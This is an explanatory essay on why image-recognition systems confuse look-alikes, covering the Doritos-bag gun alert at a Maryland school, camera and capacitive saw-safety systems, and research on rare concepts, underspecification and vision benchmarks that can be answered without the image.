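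Adversarial training is a poor remedy for confusion between natural look-alikes, such as a finger and a hot dog. Szegedy and colleagues compared it to collecting hard negatives, but it only adds pictures within a few brightness levels of existing ones, and no change that small turns a hot dog into a finger. If the training set contains no fingers, the network will only learn to resist slight alterations to hot dogs and buns. It would probably also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, as the robust networks on the leaderboard do. A few thousand photographs of fingers would be cheaper and more likely to help.

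## A snack bag reported as a gun at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, software that monitors school security cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a gun outside Kenwood High School. The object was a bag of Doritos that a 16-year-old student was holding. Police officers then pointed guns at him and his friends. Nobody had tampered with the picture, so this was a look-alike error, like mistaking a finger for a hot dog. The case is unusually well documented because the school district published a timeline, a state inspector general investigated, and the students later sued.

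### The order of events

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes the software. According to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023), the district planned to run it on 7,000 existing cameras. A company spokesperson told the paper that the technology had not yet been proven against an active shooter on a campus, though it had led to one arrest.

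The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety office should review each alert, validate or cancel it, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

| Time | Event |
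|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags the student, and Omnilert's own monitoring staff approve the picture |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
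| 7:21 | Police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

The district published most of these times. The first row and the dispatch time come from the students' complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. The student had finished his snack and put the empty bag in his pocket before the police arrived.

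### How a cancelled alert still brought the police

The district's reviewers canceled the software's false alert within two minutes, but police came anyway because the principal didn't know it had been canceled. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives the fullest account of the inspector general's findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

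The message also became more definite as it was passed on. The software had produced a possible match, which three people had rejected, but officers arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that a lawyer for the students told the New York Times that all the officers had photographs of the boy holding the bag of chips. If so, the photographs alone didn't make them doubt the report.

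District officials first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should call the central safety office. Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that there had been no false positives, though he also described contacting parents about students who turned out to have toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count toy guns as false positives, but Baltimore County may.

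### What the software reacted to

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it, and said that the picture still looked like a gun to most people. The student, whom police had shown the picture, disagreed. He described his pose as "two hands and one finger out", according to Black Enterprise's *Student Says He Was Handcuffed*. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of a hand near the hip, with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond the fingers, rather than to the bag itself.

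These explanations are hard to separate. A detector's score depends on the whole region it examines, so the fist, the protruding edge and the colour could all have contributed. Someone could test this by running the detector again with the bag edited out of the frame, and then with the hand edited out. Omnilert's press release about the Charles County sale suggests that posture matters, because it describes a process that recognises both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence". If posture adds to the score, it can be a spurious cue, because people also hold phones, keys and snacks at hip level.

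The student and his friends are Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found no evidence of it, noting that the software doesn't use race or gender. But a detector that doesn't use race can still make more errors on some people than on others, for example if a dark object stands out less against a darker hand. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test of bias.

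### Few pixels and few examples

A handgun takes up very little of a security camera's picture. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across with a 90-degree view covers a strip 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. That is 96 pixels per metre, so an 18-centimetre handgun is about 17 pixels long. If a hand hides the grip and 10 centimetres of barrel stick out, the visible part is about 10 pixels by 3. If the software reduces the frame to 640 pixels across before analysing it, this shrinks to about 3 pixels by 1. The folded edge of a snack bag sticking out of a fist could fill the same pixels. Cropping the full-size frame around each person avoids the shrinking, but the visible part of the gun is still only about 10 pixels by 3.

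A false alarm becomes more likely the longer a student stays in front of a camera. If the software checks one frame per second, it checks 300 frames in five minutes, and a single frame above the threshold triggers an alarm. The reviewer then sees only the frame in which the bag looked most like a gun.

Suitable training pictures are also hard to find because real guns rarely appear on school cameras. Developers have to rely largely on staged scenes, films, computer graphics and photographs from elsewhere. Guns in these pictures are likely to be larger, better lit and less hidden than one at the far end of a corridor, which creates a distribution shift for the object the system has to find. Pictures of harmless objects are easier to collect because every cancelled alert provides a hard negative, but training on them may make the detector miss small, half-hidden guns.

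### Why nearly every alarm is false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it looks for something that hardly ever occurs. Assume a district has 5,000 cameras, each camera gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and one real gun a year appears in view and sets off an alarm. All these figures are invented. The district then gets 5 false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year, and

precision = 1 / (1 + 1,825) = 1 / 1,826

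or about 0.05 per cent. The assumed detector is far from careless. If it checks one frame per second, each camera analyses 86,400 frames a day, so it makes one mistake in about 86 million frames.

The next table shows what might happen over ten years, with ten visible guns, if the district raised the threshold enough to cut false alarms by a factor of 10 or 50. How quickly detections fall is also an assumption, because it depends on how well the detector separates guns from look-alikes.

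| Time between false alarms per camera | False alarms in ten years | Guns detected | Guns missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 18,250 | 10 | 0 | 1 in 1,826 |
| 10,000 days | 1,825 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 229 |
| 50,000 days | 365 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 74 |

At the strictest setting, the system misses half the guns, and 73 of every 74 alarms are still false. A district that fears a shooting more than a false alarm will prefer the setting in the first row and have people sort the real alarms from the false ones.

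The same arithmetic applies to the 90 per cent confidence rating that, according to the complaint, came with the Kenwood alert. Suppose a developer had found that alerts rated 90 per cent were right 90 per cent of the time on a test set in which half the pictures showed guns. That rating would then mean that the evidence favours a gun by 9 to 1. If only one in 10,000 gun-like objects at a school is a gun, the odds become about 9 to 10,000, a probability of less than 0.1 per cent. It isn't clear whether Omnilert's rating works this way, but a principal who reads "90 per cent" on a phone is unlikely to make that correction.

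The real figures support the same conclusion. The inspector general found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. If "thousands" means 3,000, and the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's count ran for about 600 days, each camera produced an alert roughly every 1,900 days. That is within a factor of two of the assumed rate. The software may have raised more alerts than staff received, because Omnilert's reviewers could have screened some out first.

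According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students claim in their lawsuit that the same investigation found more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. This is a stronger claim than The Banner's, because an alert about a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol may need no police response even though the software raised it correctly. The true share of false alarms is probably high, but the 1 per cent figure doesn't establish it. A count of alerts also can't show how many guns the software missed.

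### How much a reviewer can filter out

Human review can, in theory, make such a system usable. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves only 1 per cent of the 1,825 false alarms each year and always approves a real gun. Police then respond to about 18 false alarms and one real gun a year. If a second reviewer who is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes must also approve each alarm, police respond to a false alarm only once every five or six years.

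The weak point is the assumption that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers who see the same blurred stills, chosen because they look like guns, will tend to be wrong about the same ones. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff approved the picture and the district's staff rejected it, so the second check worked. But the principal then examined the picture, with the video available, and still reported it. Experience may not help much either, because a reviewer in the assumed district would cancel about 1,800 alerts for every real gun and could easily become careless or too cautious.

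The chief executive of VOLT AI, a rival of Omnilert, told WTOP (*Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system*, 2026) that the Kenwood error was something "our system would never do", because a person checks each event and can replay the seconds before and after it. Omnilert also had people checking, and it sent the district a short video along with the still. Replaying the scene should catch some errors that reviewers would miss in a single frame, but VOLT AI can keep its promise that no false positives reach a school only if its reviewers never make a mistake.

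### Other false alarms and a missed gun

On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in the same county after another Omnilert alert, according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun* (Gwilliam, 2025). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also lists the case as a reported false alarm. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) mentions a clarinet that one of these systems mistook for a gun. A clarinet is a long, dark tube held in both hands, so at a few dozen pixels it resembles a rifle.

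In the best-known case of a missed gun, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's system was running at the school but raised no alarm. The company told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but the gun never came into view of one running gun detection. If that is right, the software didn't mistake the gun for something else, and a lower threshold wouldn't have helped. Omnilert now recommends turning detection on for every eligible camera. That closes gaps in coverage, but doubling the number of cameras also doubles the false alarms if the error rate stays the same.

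Cameras also can't find a gun in a backpack. Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, uses walk-through scanners made by Evolv to look for hidden weapons. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners handle about 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30 per cent, or about 4,200, set off an alert, nearly always because of laptops, cans or similar items. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a BB gun in the next. City officials credit deterrence, and they may be right, but the results would be the same if students rarely brought weapons or the scanners missed them. In a case that ended in a settlement, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in schools.

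None of these figures measures how accurately a system distinguishes real guns from harmless objects. A proper test would have people carry real or replica guns, phones, snack bags and instruments past ordinary school cameras at various distances and in various lighting, and would report both misses and false alarms. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented school shootings, although hundreds of school buildings probably use them.

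### What changed afterwards

The district retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025 and accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the original training took place, because the district had no attendance logs. These measures address what people do after an alert, so they may prevent another failure like the principal's call, but they don't make the software less likely to flag a snack bag.

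On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school system. They want damages and a court order to stop the district using the software until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on their claims. Omnilert had said after the incident that its system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. But by 19 November 2026, an Omnilert spokesperson had apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The district still uses the software in all its schools.

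## Hands near a saw blade: conductive sensors and cameras

People at Kenwood High School had several minutes to check the alert, but a table saw's spinning blade, which sticks up through a flat table, can take off a finger before the operator feels anything. A safety system for the saw therefore has to act without a human reviewer. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that American emergency departments treated 26,500 blade injuries from table saws in 2017. About 25,600 of them involved a finger, and 2,800 were amputations.

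Some saws now stop or lower the blade automatically. Those made by SawStop, an American company, detect a finger by its electrical properties. Altendorf, a German manufacturer, uses cameras and a trained model, so its saws have the usual difficulties of image recognition.

### An electrical signal on the blade

According to SawStop's manual for one of its saws, electrodes around the shaft put a weak high-frequency signal on the blade. The human body can store electric charge (capacitance), so when skin touches the blade, some of the signal passes into the body and the signal on the blade weakens. Dry wood hardly affects the signal.

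Automation World's *Sensors, Not Fingers, Stop Saw Blade* (2005) gives figures for the early saws. The capacitors tied to the blade have 115 picofarads, and a person touching the blade adds 50 to 100 more, depending on what they are standing on. If the signal weakens in proportion as the total rises, the share of it that remains after a touch is between

115 / (115 + 50) = 70 per cent and 115 / (115 + 100) = 53 per cent

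When the electronics detect such a drop, they burn through a fuse wire that holds back a strong spring. The spring pushes a block of aluminium into the blade's teeth, which dig in and stop the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. *Vision and control team to make saws safer* (Wilson, 2005) describes a demonstration in which engineers filmed a blade spinning at 3,600 turns a minute as it stopped in under 5 milliseconds, less than a third of a turn.

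### The hot dog test

The engineers used a hot dog in place of a finger, as SawStop's inventor, the physicist and patent attorney Steve Gass, had done since his first prototype. A hot dog has about the same salt and moisture content as a finger, according to LAist's *Sharp Edge*, an NPR report. In Gass's demonstration for that report, the brake fired three thousandths of a second after contact and the blade left a barely visible nick. A hot dog isn't an exact match for a finger, so Gass also tested the saw on his own. According to *Steve Gass*, a profile by the American Physical Society, the cut was 1/32 of an inch (0.8 millimetres) deep.

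The sensor can't distinguish a finger from a hot dog, but this does no harm because people don't need to cut hot dogs on a table saw. It also lets people test the brake safely with a hot dog instead of a finger.

It is less clear how much of the signal the hot dog itself absorbs. JRaef, a contributor to an electricians' forum, claims that the test works only if a bare hand is touching the hot dog, and that the saw at his workshop cut through one held by a newcomer wearing latex gloves. This is unconfirmed but plausible. The figure of 50 to 100 picofarads is for a whole body, since it depends on what the person is standing on, and a hot dog on its own is much smaller. In Gass's demonstrations the hot dog was on a board, but it is unclear from the accounts whether he was also touching it.

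The sensor can also mistake other conductive materials for a finger. Aluminium, carbon fibre and mirrored acrylic typically trigger the brake, and SawStop says very wet wood may too. To reduce these errors, the electronics also measure how fast the signal changes, because a finger changes it more abruptly than wet wood does. This doesn't prevent every error, and Oregon State University's *Table Saw Training* tells users not to cut wet or treated wood on the saw. SawStop instead offers a bypass mode, which switches off the brake and leaves the operator no better protected than on an ordinary saw.

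A fast-moving hand is another problem because the blade takes time to stop. In *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw*, a guide for users at the University of Texas, Cox warns that serious injuries are still possible at high hand speeds and recommends keeping the blade guard on.

Gass said in *'Planet Money': What does it take to make table saws safer?* (Fountain and Arnold, 2024) that his saws had saved well over 10,000 fingers. This is the company's own estimate, and it probably includes many fingers that an ordinary saw would have cut but not severed, since only about one in ten of the injuries in the CPSC's figures was an amputation.

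### Two cameras and a trained model

Altendorf makes sliding table saws, large workshop machines with a carriage that moves the wood past the blade. Its Hand Guard system, on sale since 2022, has two cameras that watch an area of about 1.56 by 1.26 metres around the blade. According to *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), a notice from BG BAU, the German construction industry's accident insurer, the saw lowers the blade below the table within 50 to 210 milliseconds if the software detects a hand in acute danger. It does this without breaking anything and is ready again within 20 seconds.

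Lowering the blade takes much longer than jamming it with aluminium, so the cameras have to detect the hand well before contact. The table shows how far a hand moves in the time each system needs.

| Hand speed | In 5 ms (SawStop) | In 50 ms (Hand Guard, fastest) | In 210 ms (Hand Guard, slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres per second | 1 mm | 10 mm | 42 mm |
| 1 metre per second | 5 mm | 50 mm | 210 mm |
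| 2 metres per second | 10 mm | 100 mm | 420 mm |

The SawStop column overstates the depth of a cut, because the blade is slowing and dropping during those 5 milliseconds. In the worst case, Hand Guard must decide while the hand is still 42 centimetres away, plus the distance the hand covers while the software analyses the picture. The monitored area therefore has to be large, so the software may have to react to some hands that would never have reached the blade.

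The model must recognise hands from many angles, in poor light, and when they are partly hidden by wood or covered in dust or glue. Altendorf's press release *HAND GUARD* (2026) says that it recognises different hand shapes and "suitable gloves". The trade magazine Furniture Production says "specified gloves", so an operator can't assume that every glove will work. The material on the table matters much less than it does for SawStop, because Hand Guard doesn't measure conductivity and so works with aluminium and damp wood.

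### What each kind of error costs

A missed hand can cost the operator several fingers, while a needless stop costs money or time. Suppose that M is the cost of a miss, F is the cost of a needless stop, and p is the probability that a hand is in danger, given what the sensor has measured. Stopping is the cheaper choice whenever p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

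After a SawStop brake fires, the owner has to replace the brake cartridge and sometimes the blade. If, to use invented figures, that costs $200 and failing to stop for a hand in danger costs $50,000, the saw should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.4 per cent. If Hand Guard's 20-second interruption costs $1, its threshold falls to 0.002 per cent. Hands in danger are rare, as guns at schools are, so most stops at these thresholds would be false, but a false stop doesn't send armed police to anyone, as a false gun alert can.

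In practice, needless stops do more harm than this, because owners are tempted to switch off the protection on a saw that keeps stopping. Operators also normally work with their hands close to the blade, so a very low threshold could make the saw unusable. In its 2026 press release, Altendorf says that a larger AI database reduces unintentional activations, which it calls a key factor for everyday acceptance. All Hand Guard machines delivered since August 2025 have the improved version.

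Altendorf gives no figures for this improvement and doesn't report whether the number of missed hands changed. More training pictures can reduce both needless stops and missed hands, but a higher threshold would also have reduced needless stops, while causing more misses. The new version also lets operators temporarily switch off the protection for certain jobs, whereas according to BG BAU's 2023 notice, Hand Guard cannot be switched off.

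### Would a camera system stop for a sausage?

No reliable source seems to report whether Hand Guard reacts to a sausage. The nearest evidence is a trade fair demonstration of a touch-free saw from a rival, SCM, which used a sausage because the fair's rules ruled out using a hand. Gensmer's forum post about a video of the event, *SCM joins Felder, Altendorf with touch-less safety system*, gives a viewer's impression that the system used cameras. If Gensmer was right, the model may have mistaken the sausage for a finger, or SCM may have prepared it for the demonstration.

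Hand Guard's response to a hot dog would depend on its training pictures, and either result would be harmless and reveal little about safety. A hot dog is a fair test of SawStop because it shares with a finger the electrical property that the sensor measures, but a camera system needs to be tested with something that looks like a hand, ideally in many poses and different gloves.

The CPSC's proposed safety standard would have raised the same problem. It would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at 1 metre per second. To test both kinds of saw fairly, the probe would have had to resemble a finger electrically for saws with conductive sensors and visually for saws with cameras. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and doesn't intend to issue a final rule.

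### Why the blade guard has to stay

IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, examined Hand Guard from 2019 to 2022. IFA (2024) reports that its tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and the position of the hands. The system passed its type examination, the official test of a machine's design, but IFA classed it as an assistance system rather than a protective device. A protective device would need proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for a system based on machine learning. The saw must therefore keep its blade guard, a cover that also protects the operator from flying chips.

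Arithmetic supports IFA's caution. A system with a miss rate of m has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of handling all of n emergencies, so n trials without a miss rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates above about 3/n. Showing that a system misses fewer than one hand in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a miss, and the result would apply only to the kinds of hand and lighting tested. Ten settings for each of IFA's five factors would make 100,000 combinations.

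According to BG BAU's notice, a 15-month trial of 50 machines proved the system effective and reliable. The trial was equivalent to running one saw for about 62 years. Gass estimated in 2005 that a plant with ten saws has about one accident a year, which would imply roughly six accidents during the trial. Even if the system had prevented all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39 per cent. The actual evidence is stronger, because the cameras also react to hands that would have stopped short of the blade, and IFA ran its own tests. The trial was probably better suited to measuring how often the saw stops needlessly than how often it misses a hand.

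The certificate also requires the control system to meet the middle of five reliability grades. The model can still miss a hand when all the electronics work perfectly.

Each time the operator starts the machine, Hand Guard's cameras must detect both of the operator's hands before the blade will turn. This start-up test checks the hands that will be near the blade that day, but it can't prove that the model recognises every hand. The model could still miss a hand if the operator later puts on unfamiliar gloves or holds the hand in an odd position. A second person working at the saw should do the test separately.

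The guard can fail too, because people often adjust it badly, and IFA says serious hand injuries keep happening as a result. The guard and the cameras fail for different reasons, so each can cover some of the other's failures, unless operators come to trust the cameras and neglect the guard.

### The Fraunhofer comparison

Altendorf Group's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023) is the only source here that directly compares the two approaches. Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, tested one saw with cameras and another with a capacitive sensor. It moved test pieces towards the blades at speeds from 0.2 metres per second, a slow working pace, to 2 metres per second, typical of a hand that slips. Both systems reliably detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system prevented damage to them in every test.

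Altendorf describes the capacitive sensor as reacting a few millimetres before contact. This description fits its competitor Felder's system, which uses the blade as a sensor and drops it undamaged, better than SawStop, which reacts to contact. The description is believable because a hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses 5 millimetres in 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves the saw almost no time to react.

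But Altendorf published the result and benefits from it, and its press release doesn't identify who paid for the study. The release also doesn't describe the test pieces or how deeply the capacitive saw cut them, so the damage could have been anything from a scratch to a severed finger. Altendorf's claim that capacitive systems prevent serious injuries only at slow speeds goes further than the statement it quotes from Fraunhofer's researcher. The comparison is also weak evidence about recognition, because both systems detected everything in it. A camera system's likely weakness is failing to recognize an unusual hand or glove, which a study of speed wouldn't reveal.

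### Changing the sensor

Developers who can't prove that a model recognises every hand can keep a second safeguard, as IFA required, or measure something other than appearance. SawStop did the latter with a sensor that works regardless of skin colour, tattoos or lighting. In a German project on saws, *Lernfähiges, berührungsloses Infrarot-Sensorsystem für Schutzeinrichtungen an Sägen* (2012), Oliver Schwaneberg and colleagues developed another option, an infrared sensor to detect hands without contact.

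The best sensor depends on what the machine cuts. A butcher's saw cuts meat, so it would be useless if it stopped for anything electrically similar to a hot dog. DGUV (2020), the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, describes two solutions for band saws in the food industry. In the first, a belt or conductive gloves connect the operator electrically to the machine, which stops when the operator's skin or glove touches the blade. In the second, the operator wears coloured gloves, and a camera system stops the saw when that colour comes too close to the blade. Recognising a colour chosen by the employer is much easier than recognising every possible hand, but the system does not protect someone who forgets the gloves.

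## Why larger models and more data have not removed these errors

Unlike a saw, which can measure something other than appearance, a bird app has only the picture. Developers have mostly relied on larger models and more training data, and this has worked well on tests such as ImageNet-A. Researchers have offered several explanations for the errors that remain. Some things are rare in training pictures, developers can't tell from the usual tests which of two models is more reliable, and they have more to gain from improving other skills. They also can't test a system on every kind of picture it may be given.

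### Rare things and the cost of learning them

Web pictures show a few things very often and most things rarely. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this affects CLIP models. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 standard tests and counted them in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They searched the captions for each concept and used a tagging program to look for it in the pictures. They counted a picture only if both methods found the concept, because in 5 to 36 per cent of the pairs, depending on the training set, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

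Accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of pictures by the same factor. The table shows this for an invented object that a model recognises 30 per cent of the time after training on 100 pictures, with b set at 10 points.

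| Pictures of the object | Accuracy | Extra pictures for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

If one web picture in a million shows the object, a developer who collects pictures at random needs a billion to reach 40 per cent accuracy and ten billion to reach 50 per cent.

The trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and also in models trained only on artificial pictures. Different web collections also tended to lack the same things. The researchers built a test, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and eggnog. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

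Later studies have mostly supported the link. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often each of two objects appears in the training data predicts how well CLIP handles pictures containing both. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on artificial pictures of unusual pairs. Accuracy differed by 18 points depending on how often the paired words had appeared together in training, and larger models helped only a little.

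Outsiders can't count the training pictures of commercial models, so researchers use word frequency in text as a substitute. In *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o guessed what people had built in the game Minecraft, and it did better when the answer was a common word. The correlation was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on how the researchers grouped the words, but correlations between group averages look stronger than those between single answers. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar link for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, based on how often the names of emotions appear in books.

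All of this evidence is correlational, and rare things may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake looks like other small snakes, while a car looks like little else. The steep cost in the table also assumes random collection, and a developer can choose which pictures to use. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, tested this by sorting training pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar images. They then decided how many to draw from each cluster with the formula

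Sᵢ = T × cᵢ^α / (c₁^α + c₂^α + … + cₙ^α)

where cᵢ is the size of cluster i, Sᵢ is the number drawn from it and T is the total. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary random sampling. With their preferred value of 0.2, a cluster of a million pictures supplies only 4 times as many as a cluster of a thousand, instead of 1,000 times as many.

One training method mostly repeats existing pictures of rare things. For the same number of pictures seen in training, it raised accuracy on Let It Wag! to 46.5 per cent, from 35.5 per cent with a fixed random selection. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 64.5 to 69.2 per cent. A model can therefore learn more from existing pictures of rare things than expected from the trend. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) also reports large gains over random sampling, especially on rare concepts.

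However, resampling can't supply what the captions leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that people don't mention what seems obvious. The word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent of captions in LAION, a large web collection, but only about 0.2 per cent of the data helps a model learn about time, such as whether a scene comes before or after an event. The same habit could keep fingers out of captions, since someone posting a photograph of a ring has little reason to write "finger". Missing names also contributed to the errors on bird species and aircraft types.

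### Equal scores and different behaviour

Training can also produce many different models that score about the same on the usual test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, changing only the random start of its fine-tuning. They then tested the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, a test made of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation or simulated snow.

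The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical copy was from the average.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

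If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies usually differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which is about 11 points on pixelated photographs and half a point on ordinary ones. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on damaged photographs, so a developer who picked the best copy on the ordinary test would be choosing almost at random for damaged ones. D'Amour and colleagues also found that ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

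Underspecification can't explain most of the failures, though. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on ObjectNet, and their scores were so close that choosing the best one would hardly help. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy on unusual pictures mostly follows accuracy on ordinary ones.

Underspecification has more influence on which pictures a model gets wrong than on how many. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25 per cent of the ImageNet photographs from the same categories. In some of these cases both labels were wrong. Still, retraining a model could move its errors to new pictures without changing its test score. Tests on damaged or unusual pictures help a developer choose between copies, but only for problems that someone has thought to test.

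### Tests that don't need the picture

Developers may also have little reason to fix rare errors, because an average score counts every test picture equally. If 5 of 10,000 test pictures show a confusing look-alike, getting all five right adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the score, less than a slight improvement on common objects would add.

Developers of vision-language models also compete on reasoning and knowledge. They rarely publish how they divide their spending, so the evidence that this competition has reduced spending on vision is indirect. Much of it comes from vision tests in which models can answer some questions correctly without seeing the pictures.

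*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. Five models were given the text of each question without its image, and the question was removed if their average accuracy was above 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for yes-or-no questions. This removed 40.7 per cent of the questions. On one set of questions about science diagrams, the models were right 66.7 per cent of the time without seeing the diagrams. In a separate test, 12 models saw the images and averaged over 90 per cent on about half of all the questions, so those questions were of little use for comparing models.

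*DatBench* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, removed 72 per cent of the questions in its "general" category for the same reason. One of them asks for the colour of a toilet, and a model that answers "white" without looking will usually be right. The share is so high partly because, for some kinds of question, one correct answer from any of 27 models was enough to remove the question.

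*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models. Four leading models of 2025 kept, on average, 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the images. The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions only |
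|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |

The third column is good evidence that the questions contain many clues to their answers. The last column makes the models look worse than they are. MicroVQA has five options per question, so at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. The researchers removed 77 per cent, and many of those may have been removed because a model guessed correctly. GPT-5.1 had already got the remaining questions wrong without the image, which helps explain how it could score below chance.

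Some tests do require the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points on the benchmark's simplest version. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing images hardly changed scores on some tasks but lowered scores on others by up to 60 points.

Flawed questions may also distort model rankings less than they distort scores. Yuan and colleagues kept fewer than a third of their questions, yet the ranking of 27 models stayed almost the same. Asadi and colleagues found that rankings changed on two of three benchmarks, but they compared only three models.

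Incentives can't fully explain these errors, because ImageNet accuracy was the field's most prominent measure for years and the best models still mistook a hammer for a shovel. However, weak tests let developers raise many scores by improving only the language model, as experiments by Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt showed.

### What no test can cover

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd picture, such as a finger in a bun or an overturned bus, and each makes up one photograph in 100,000. Together they are 1 per cent of all photographs. The chance that a particular kind is missing from a random test of 50,000 photographs is

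(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 61%

so about 610 of the 1,000 kinds never appear in the test. A service that handles 10 million photographs a day would meet each kind about 100 times a day.

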